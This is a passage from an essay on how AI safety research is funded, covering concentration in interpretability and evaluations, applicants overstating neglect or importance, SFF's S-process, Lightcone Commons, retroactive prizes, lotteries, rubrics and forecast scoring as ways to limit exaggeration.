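The genealogy also finds about 37 times as many interpretability papers as one would expect from the roughly $1 million in grants it attributes to the subject, given the average number of papers per dollar across agendas. Most of the funding must be missing from that total, since even 100 researchers paid $100,000 each would cost $10 million a year, so the ratio is not evidence that interpretability is short of money. The total leaves out lab salaries and venture capital, including $50 million for the interpretability company Goodfire, and another $83.6 million in grants is not assigned to any specific agenda.

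Interpretability has not clearly crowded out the rest of the field either. From 2021 to 2025, the annual number of interpretability papers grew about 9.5-fold, from 69 to 657, while the number of AI safety papers as a whole grew nearly 11-fold, from 351 to 3,813. Both counts depend on keyword searches, which miss some papers and include irrelevant ones, but they show no increase in interpretability's share of published research during its most heavily promoted years. Its claims may still have drawn researchers away from other agendas before 2021, or drawn away the most talented ones without changing its share of papers.

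### The rush into evaluations in 2024

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is a clearer example of concentration. In late 2024 someone sorted its technical AI safety grants for that year by subject, mostly by reading their titles. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of the $28 million total, and funding for everything else had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The person who sorted the grants worried that the field would know exactly when dangerous AI had arrived but be unable to do anything about it.

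A member of the funder's staff replied that the list was incomplete because some grants weren't on the website yet. The funder has put the year's total at about $50 million. About $19 million of the listed grants were for evaluations, so evaluations could have received anywhere from 38% of the total, if none of the missing money went to them, to 82%, if all of it did. The list also left out most of the money for training and recruiting researchers, which came from a separate programme. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, six times the total on the list.

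Applicants' exaggerations probably contributed little to this concentration. Most of the evaluation grants followed a call for proposals on benchmarks, so the funder had chosen the subject before anyone applied. Advocates may have persuaded the funder earlier that evaluations were essential, for example by claiming that nobody can regulate AI without them. But AI models had also become capable enough to be worth testing for dangerous abilities, and governments were setting up institutes to do so. The staff member argued that evaluations can reduce risk indirectly, by convincing people that they need safeguards.

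The concentration didn't last, and the funder's early 2025 call for technical research covered 21 areas. Changing direction this quickly limits the damage from any one mistake, although researchers who spent two years learning to build benchmarks can't change so easily.

### What experts say the field needs

An independent ranking of research areas would help to show which are neglected. *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas by importance and by how easily researchers could make progress. But an area with high ratings may already have plenty of researchers. Identifying neglected areas would require comparing the ratings with reliable figures for staff and money, and the Arb Research estimates are often uncertain by a factor of ten. Specialists may also overrate the areas they chose to work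 in.

Lists of priorities have the same limitation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes evaluations of AI systems and assessments of the risk of losing control of them. Evaluations can be a priority and already have enough funding. A long list is also easy to agree on because no one has to say which areas should get less.

### Whether jobs and funding discourage ambition

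Researchers might exaggerate less if modest projects paid better than ambitious ones. Dan Braun, who works on interpretability, started a debate about this in 2026 by thanking people whose ambitious safety research hadn't worked out. He wrote that job and funding incentives are "biased against research ambition", and that these people had mostly gone without riches or recognition. His later examples of valuable ambitious work included agent foundations, the theory of deep learning, some interpretability and Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI. He guessed that Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety work at a lab.

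One respondent agreed about jobs, because AI companies push their staff towards problems that matter to the company now, but disagreed about funding. This person thought interpretability had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have done something more useful. They also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse, and wished researchers had become pragmatic sooner or made more careful claims about their progress. The respondent directly blames overstatement for distorting the field, but this is one person's judgment and depends on what the researchers would otherwise have done.

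Another commenter argued that trying to be ambitious often makes research worse, because people ignore interesting results that don't yet fit a grand plan. A third thought it reasonable to hold ambitious proposals to a higher standard, since they are harder to do well and tend to come from less experienced people.

A Coefficient Giving grantmaker then said they could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for technical work that used mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety. They counted only work by people who were trying to reduce the risk of misalignment and knew the literature on the forum LessWrong well. The grantmaker didn't claim that this was enough, and wanted Coefficient to spend more. But the grants show that ambitious mathematical work can get substantial funding.

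Forty million dollars is about 11% of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, and about 4% of what it expects to commit in 2026. Coefficient also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which pioneered AI control. Redwood alone will therefore receive nearly as much per year as all the mathematical work on Coefficient's list.

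The balance has since changed. Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient, four times the grantmaker's annual figure, and wants to put rigorous alignment research on a more equal footing with the labs' work. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Resolution was about a month old when it announced the grant in July. Its founders include Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post to apply an area of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment. But the money will mainly support approaches that the founders favour, so three researchers working on another mathematical agenda may still struggle to find funding.

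Coefficient also encourages ambition before anyone submits a proposal. Its grantmaker Jake Mendel writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, for instance by suggesting agendas to promising researchers or steering applicants towards bolder plans. This could correct a bias against ambition, but it could also teach applicants that Coefficient wants bold plans. A bold plan would then no longer show how promising the applicant thinks the work is.

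Some frontier labs also fund outside research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for the UK's Alignment Project and argues that alignment research needs to "scale diversity". The sum is less than a twentieth of Resolution's grant, but it is spread over many projects.

Braun later said he wasn't criticising grantmakers, since he thought any field would struggle to fund researchers who lacked conventional qualifications and couldn't promise results soon. He added that leading interpretability researchers could review far more proposals than funders ask them to. More reviews might help funders recognise good ambitious work. However, another commenter suspected that only a few dozen people could judge such proposals, and that most of them would prefer their own ideas.

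The debate supports Braun's view of jobs better than his view of funding. It also shows that ambition doesn't require overstatement, since a researcher can try to solve the whole alignment problem while admitting that success is unlikely. Modest work can also be overstated, as when a researcher runs a routine experiment and claims that safety depends on it. An evaluator who rewards ambition without checking the claims will get more overstatement along with more ambitious work.

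### When "neglected" is a selling point

Many funders look for neglected problems, because one more person should make a bigger difference where few people are working. Coefficient Giving describes its goal as progress on "the most important and neglected problems". Applicants therefore have a reason to exaggerate how neglected their agenda is, as well as how important.

Small changes in the description can make a large difference. Suppose each doubling of effort on an agenda brings the same benefit, a common assumption in this kind of analysis. Then:

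value of one more researcher = k ÷ number of researchers already there

Suppose the value of adding a researcher to an agenda is k/n, where n is the number of people already working on it and k depends on how important and tractable it is. Arb Research estimated that between 5 and 50 people worked on AI control. The next researcher looks ten times as valuable if an applicant uses the lower figure instead of the higher one, and the same source supports both. Applicants can lower the number further by leaving out unpublished work at the labs, or by defining their agenda narrowly, which can make almost any project look neglected.

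Funders and established organisations use the same language, as DeepMind's interpretability team did for its pragmatic approach. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research on mathematical guarantees for AI, calls its area "important, underserved, and ripe". The company AE Studio has about 15 staff on its "Neglected Approaches" approach, which looks for good ideas that others have overlooked and favours methods that make AI both safer and more capable. Labs will have a commercial reason to adopt any such method it finds, so the method may not stay neglected for long.

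A true claim of neglect can also go out of date. The pseudonymous researcher Prometheus left a job in cybersecurity in 2022 to work on what he jokingly calls the "Extremely Neglected, Yet Conveniently Super Important Thing". Soon afterwards OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI became one of the most discussed subjects in the world. Similarly, ARIA now plans to put more emphasis on applications in its programme on mathematical guarantees, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, where many companies already work on making systems reliable.

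An agenda may also have few researchers because most people who considered it thought it was a bad idea. Suppose 20 people independently assess an agenda that is no better than average, and their errors are normally distributed around zero. The most optimistic of them will overrate it by 1.87 standard deviations on average. If only that person decides to work on it, the agenda will have a single researcher who sincerely believes it is both excellent and neglected. Before treating the lack of researchers as a reason to fund the agenda, an evaluator would need to know whether other researchers had never heard of it or had considered it and turned it down.

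## What funders and training programmes do to limit overstatement

Funders and training programmes can limit overstatement by rewarding exaggerated claims less, by choosing evaluators who make different mistakes, or by spreading grants so that each mistake does less harm. Several already use some of these methods, but often for other reasons, such as speed or fairness, and hardly anyone has tested whether they make applicants' claims more accurate.

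### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides each decision among several part-time evaluators, whom it calls recommenders. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* credits the method to Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka. The S stands for "simulation". A round has six steps:

1. Applicants request a Speculation Grant, an early payment that about 40 trusted people can approve. A successful request guarantees them a place in the main round. Recommenders can add other applicants but rarely do.
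2. Each recommender draws a curve for each project, stating how valuable the first dollar would be and at what amount another dollar would add nothing.
3. Recommenders read each other's notes, discuss them and revise their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, according to how much it trusts each one's judgment.
5. Software hands out the money in small steps. Each step goes to the recommender whom the funder values most at that point, and then to the project which that recommender values most.
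6. The funder makes final adjustments and can reject any recommendation.

The curves limit what an applicant gains by exaggerating. Suppose a recommender has $200,000 to divide between two projects. She values the first dollar to project X at 10, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $200,000. For project Y, the value starts at 6 and falls steadily to zero at $300,000. X gets about $114,000 and Y about $86,000. If X's applicant persuades her that every dollar is worth twice as much, X's grant rises by only 31%, to $150,000. An applicant could gain more by also persuading her that the project can use a larger budget.

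The process does less to remove the recommenders' own errors. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that it favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes. Suppose six recommenders with equal budgets judge the proposals in the earlier grant example, each with an independent error of 1, and a tenth of the proposals get funding:

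| How the fund chooses | Average true value of funded projects | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| One recommender's score | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Highest of six scores | About 1.5 | About 1.9 |
| Average of six scores | 1.62 | 0.27 |

Backing individual recommenders' favourites, as the S-process does, chooses projects nearly as well as averaging, but anyone who reads only the most enthusiastic recommender's notes will greatly overestimate the funded projects. The comparison assumes that recommenders disagree only because of errors. If one of them knows something the others don't, averaging could rule out an excellent project that the S-process would fund.

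SFF partly combines the two approaches. Its software averages everyone's curves to create an extra recommender, called the Synthetic Mean Recommender. This recommender accounted for 10% of the money recommended in 2025 and 16% in 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists how much each group of recommenders gave to each project. The Freedom Track recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, which supports research on intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems. The Main Track, which directed a similar total, recommended $12,000. For MATS, the Main Track recommended $289,000 and the Freedom Track nothing. The gaps are larger than the actual disagreement, because once one group has funded a project, another has less reason to add money. But they suggest that an agenda can get substantial support without persuading everyone.

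### The 2026 round

SFF divided its 2026 recommenders into three tracks. They could fund projects outside their own track.

| Track | Special concern | Recommenders | Planned ($m) | Recommended ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | None | 6 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom | Avoiding concentrations of authority | 3 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness | Using AI to empower the disempowered | 3 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Synthetic Mean | None | None | No estimate | 10.40 |

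Three of the twelve recommenders therefore directed about half the money, which shows that a funder can gather many opinions and still mostly follow a few of them.

The round also overloaded its recommenders. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, had told them to expect about 30 hours of work, but the number of proposals had grown from about 120 to about 200. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by a Main Track recommender, says recommenders were asked to score their interest in 150 to 200 applications in one hour, or about 20 seconds each. The recommender read no application in full, and colleagues often relied on AI summaries. SFC replied that recommenders shared out the detailed work and had to form opinions on only 50 proposals. Within 30 hours, that still allows at most 36 minutes per proposal, and less once meetings are counted.

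Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thought the process "was clearly breaking down", though his overall view was still positive. The Main Track critic guessed that SFF's grants probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. But hurried evaluators have to rely more on applicants' own summaries, which makes exaggeration more rewarding.

As another check during the round, SFC asked a panel of nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposals whose possible harms were in dispute. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) acknowledges that SFC first told recommenders that the panel could veto grants, when its opinions were only advisory. SFC chose organisations that it had worked with or recommended for funding. One of them, FAR.AI, was in line for $919,000 from the 2025 round. Such organisations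 know the field well, but they may be judging their competitors' proposals.

SFF's matching pledges could encourage more salesmanship. In 2025, about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million it recommended depended on grantees raising money from other donors. Those donors provide a second evaluation of a grantee's work, but the need to convince them also gives the grantee another reason to advertise.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

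SFF's recommenders see each other's notes before they settle their scores. Discussion can expose an exaggerated claim, but it can also spread one person's mistake to the whole group. SFC says its software records every edit, so it could publish a comparison of the scores before and after discussion, which would help show how many independent opinions a funder is getting.

Many recommenders also return. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six recommenders, three of whom served again in 2025. A commenter on *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* estimates that three to six of the six to twelve recommenders usually return. Experience helps recommenders judge applicants' records, so a completely new group each year could be easier to fool.

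Some SFF recommenders run organisations that apply to the fund. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were on the Main Track in 2025. That round recommended $1.6 million for the institute, nearly all of it on the advice of a separate group, the Freedom Track. Using several groups let SFF consult experts without relying on them to judge their own employer.

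*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* argues that recommenders, too, will tell funders what they want to hear and recommend projects that funders will feel happy about. Habryka replied that recommenders also criticise each other, whereas a foundation's staff share a reputation and tend to present a united front. Both could be true, because criticism from a rival will expose a weak argument for an agenda, but nobody has a reason to attack an assumption that all the recommenders and the funder share.

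### What Lightcone Commons changed

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to open a version of the S-process to more donors. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) warns that applicants have an incentive "to pitch themselves aggressively", which often makes evaluation adversarial. Donors can follow several evaluators, bring their own, or choose projects themselves. If one donor would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets and the second donor pays the rest.

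Evaluators no longer have to look at every application, so they can concentrate on subjects they know. This should help them notice when a proposal ignores a better method. But an unfamiliar agenda may have only one or two knowledgeable evaluators, and they may support it. The NIH study found that experts can be both better informed about work like their own and biased towards it.

The platform also lets donors choose people to make immediate grants, and encourages donors to give bigger budgets to those whose grants later look impactful. This resembles the track record in the signal-jamming model, except that here the record belongs to the evaluator. These budgets still depend on other evaluators' opinions, so a group that shares a mistaken view could keep promoting the people who act on it.

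Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct. If they directed all of the roughly $45 million expected in the first round at the full rate, they would earn about $900,000, an average of $60,000 each. The fee pays for careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for persuading donors that their own judgment is unusually good. Habryka suggests that a donor who knows none of the evaluators should spend about ten hours reading their work and watching their debates.

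Lightcone Commons is only a partly independent check on SFF. Tallinn and Moskovitz have funded both, and at least three of the platform's 15 evaluators (Scott Alexander, Mowshowitz and Soares) were SFF recommenders in 2024 or 2025, so the platform may repeat some of SFF's mistakes. But the 15 include people who disagree publicly about AI, and donors can add outsiders. Manifund found no published results from the first round as of 1 November 2026, so it's too early to say which agendas benefited.

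### Paying for finished work

A retroactive prize rewards researchers for work they have already done. The evaluator doesn't have to guess whether an experiment will succeed, so an applicant can't gain by exaggerating its chances.

The Corrigibility Research Fund gives grants for planned work and prizes for completed work. According to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), it planned to award at least $200,000 in 2026, about half in grants and half in prizes. By the end of September it had awarded $132,000 in grants and $75,000 in prizes, and it hoped to award more than $60,000 in further prizes in December.

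Max Harms, who runs the fund, said he had allocated some of the prize money to a critic of corrigibility, and that he might reward a strong argument that the research is harmful. This is a valuable precedent, because researchers usually have little to gain from showing that an agenda matters less than its advocates think. But Harms decides alone, so whether critics get paid depends on his fairness, and he says in *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* that this is his first time making grants.

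Prizes help because judges can see the results, but judges can still overrate how much a real result will reduce risk. Suppose half the variance of the errors in the earlier grant example comes from predicting results and half from judging their importance. Once the results are in, only the second half remains. If the fund then rewards the tenth of projects that look best, the average overestimate falls from 1.24 to 0.72 and the average true value rises from 1.24 to 1.43.

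The main drawback of prizes is that some researchers can't afford to wait for the money. Someone who needs $50,000 to live on for six months and has a one-in-five chance of winning would need a $250,000 prize to break even on average, and would need savings or a loan in the meantime. An earlier contest for work on corrigibility and a related problem received 118 submissions and gave seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five of $1,000. Even if all seven main winners had received the maximum, the average submission would have earned less than $1,000. Such prizes are a useful bonus for people with salaries, including staff at frontier labs, but they can't replace grants for newcomers.

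The Corrigibility Research Fund's grants help only a few of the people who can't wait. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* reports that more than 100 applicants asked for about $2.5 million in total, around 19 times what the fund could give.

Prizes work better when everyone can see whether someone has earned them. SFF has offered $5 million to $20 million for starting a system in which frontier labs inspect each other's security under independent supervision. Judges can check much more easily whether an inspection took place than whether an alignment theory made AI safer. SFF will also consider grants to help people prepare for inspections. These make the prize more accessible, but SFF again has to judge some applicants on their promises.

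### Lotteries among good proposals

The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its reviewers cannot separate proposals close to the funding line. In 2022, the British Academy began a broader trial, using a draw to choose among all small research grant applications that passed a quality threshold.

A lottery weakens the reward for exaggeration only if it includes many of the applicants. Suppose a funder has 1,000 proposals and 100 grants, with everything else as in the earlier example, where evaluators can't tell a high claim from a valuable project. The table compares a candid applicant with the same applicant after adding 1 to the claim, assuming everyone else stays candid.

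| How the funder chooses | Chance if candid | Chance if inflated | Average true value of funded projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 100 | 10% | 28% | 1.24 |
| Fund the top 50 and draw 50 from the next 100 | 10% | 27% | 1.19 |
| Draw 100 from the top 500 | 10% | 15% | 0.56 |

With the narrow lottery, an applicant already in the draw gains nothing from a slightly bolder claim. But a bolder claim can still lift an applicant into the draw, or from the draw to a guaranteed grant. The lottery replaces one threshold with two that are each worth half as much to cross, so applicants gain almost as much from exaggerating as before.

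The broad lottery removes most of the reward for exaggeration, but the funded projects are worth less than half as much. The loss would be smaller in absolute terms if evaluators were worse at identifying good projects, because the lottery would discard less useful judgment. A funder would therefore want such a broad lottery only if it believed that its evaluators were poor or that exaggeration was very harmful.

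There is little evidence on how lotteries affect applicants' claims. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for one type of grant since 2013. In a survey published in 2020, most applicants said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications. That fits the idea that people still work hard to get into the draw, though time spent is an imperfect guide to exaggeration.

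Lotteries are easier to justify as a way of spreading research across agendas. Avin's simulations suggested that choosing some projects at random can help a field explore, and a draw also stops evaluators from favouring familiar agendas in every close decision. But a lottery helps only the proposals that reach the draw, so an agenda that every evaluator rejects at the first stage has no chance of being selected.

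### Asking for less salesmanship

UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, stopped requiring separate impact statements in 2020. Applicants could still discuss the benefits of their work in the main proposal. No evaluation seems to have shown whether exaggeration fell or moved into the main proposal.

Removing the section on expected benefits from an application form doesn't change the reward for a good assessment, so it should reduce exaggeration only if evaluators also give claims about benefits less weight. It does save time, and applicants no longer have to invent benefits for work whose uses nobody can foresee.

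Alignment funders have to consider importance, because they fund the work to reduce risk, but they can rely less on applicants to assess it. Habryka kept the Lightcone Commons application to four required parts, which Mowshowitz lists as what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and logistical details. None of these requires applicants to explain why their agenda matters. They can still make bold claims about its importance, but they don't need to make any to complete the form.

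SFC argues that a shorter, simpler application form would attract more low-effort submissions, leaving evaluators less attention for careful ones. AI-written applications make this problem worse.

### Written criteria and scores

A scoring rubric lists what a funder values and how many points each item is worth. The former head of the Center for AI Policy spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services that used rubrics. One rubric awarded up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as promised, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for raising their incomes. Independent judges scored whatever the organisers couldn't count, and everyone could see the final scores.

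He thinks AI safety funders should do the same but remain free to overrule a score if they explain why. A rubric would stop an evaluator from forgiving a weakness in one agenda and rejecting another for the same weakness. Applicants would also know what they have to prove, and outsiders could criticise the funder's priorities.

A grantmaker objected that applicants would aim for the score instead of the goal. If advocates earned points for meeting members of Congress, they might arrange hundreds of useless meetings. The proposed remedy is to score the quality of the meetings too, and to keep adding criteria until cheating is harder than doing the work.

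Scoring with a rubric works well for apartments because an inspector can count them, but nobody can measure how much an agenda reduces risk in the same way. A rubric that gives 20 points for "importance" still depends on the evaluator's opinion, and one that gives 20 points for a complete theory of change rewards people who are good at writing one. The Long-Term Future Fund asked evaluators to score each application from −5 to +5 and accepted those whose average passed a threshold. This made it easier to combine opinions but didn't show applicants or outsiders the reasons for them.

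Criteria can also spread a funder's mistake to every evaluator. If a funder overrates interpretability and writes a rubric that rewards understanding a model's internal workings, all the evaluators will favour interpretability, including those who might have chosen differently. Rubrics are most useful for things evaluators can check, such as whether an applicant compared the method with the best simple alternative.

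### Forecasts, failure conditions and rivals

Funders could ask researchers to state in advance what they expect to happen, what would change their minds, and which other method might do the job better. In the hypothetical case of a test that caught 70 of 100 attempts by a model to fail on purpose, a funder might ask for three probabilities:

- The test will catch at least 60 of 100 attempts by a model that another team trained.
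- It will catch at least ten more than the best cheaper test.
- A frontier lab will use it within two years.

The second question would show that a comparison with the cheaper test, which caught 68, is missing. None of the questions measures the agenda's full importance, but a researcher who gives the new test a 20% chance of beating the cheaper one will find it hard to argue that AI can't be safe without the new test.

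A funder can score each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and researchers get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A researcher who believes that something has a 30% chance of happening can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming 60%.

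A single forecast is weak evidence of whether a researcher is overconfident, because an event with a 60% chance fails to happen 40% of the time. Ten forecasts are much more informative. If a researcher gives ten independent events a 60% chance each and only three happen, the researcher was either overconfident or unlucky. If the 60% estimates were right, three or fewer would happen only about 5% of the time.

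Scoring applicants' forecasts discourages exaggeration only if the score affects them later. An applicant who needs a grant today may accept a bad score in two years, and one who leaves the field will not be affected by it. Applicants can also choose easy questions to forecast, so the funder should write some of the questions. Unlike simply penalising failure, scoring forecasts still rewards an applicant who attempts something difficult and honestly gives it a 5% chance of success.

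Some funders make their own forecasts. Longview says it includes quantitative predictions when it recommends a grant to donors. In 2022 Open Philanthropy reviewed more than 700 predictions its staff had made about grants in many fields, and found them fairly well calibrated, except that staff were overconfident about things they considered nearly certain. However, staff had usually scored their own predictions, which were mostly about a grantee's progress rather than how much good the grant did.

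Retrospectives on alignment grants are less common and have the same limit. Still, repeated checks would show which applicants and evaluators tend to be too optimistic about the early steps, which would help a funder decide whose claims to discount.

### Which part of the problem each measure addresses

| Measure | Effect on applicants' claims | Effect on evaluators' errors | Effect on the spread of funding |
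|---|---|---|---|
| Many evaluators | Rivals may expose weak claims | Helps if their errors differ | Supports agendas that only some evaluators like |
| Retroactive prizes | Researchers can't gain by overstating the odds of a result | Judges may still overrate its importance | Depends on the judges |
| Narrow lottery | Almost none | Removes bias from close decisions | Slightly wider |
| Broad lottery | Exaggeration pays much less | Gives evaluators less influence | Wider, at a high cost in quality |
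| No separate impact statement | Probably small | None | None |
| Rubrics | Helps with claims that someone can check | Makes judgments more consistent, including mistaken ones | Depends on the criteria |
| Forecasts and rival methods | Discourages exaggeration about early steps | Can reveal overconfident evaluators | None directly |
| MATS's places for diversity | None | Partly offsets advisers' biases | Wider |

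Forecasts and comparisons with rival methods seem the most promising way to improve claims, because they add evidence instead of only changing how evaluators combine opinions. They also take fairly little effort. A funder could ask on its next application form how the proposed method will compare with a simpler one, then check the answer when the grant ends. Even this would not change shared beliefs about the later steps, so funders would still need evaluators who disagree about those steps and some money for agendas that most evaluators think are wrong.
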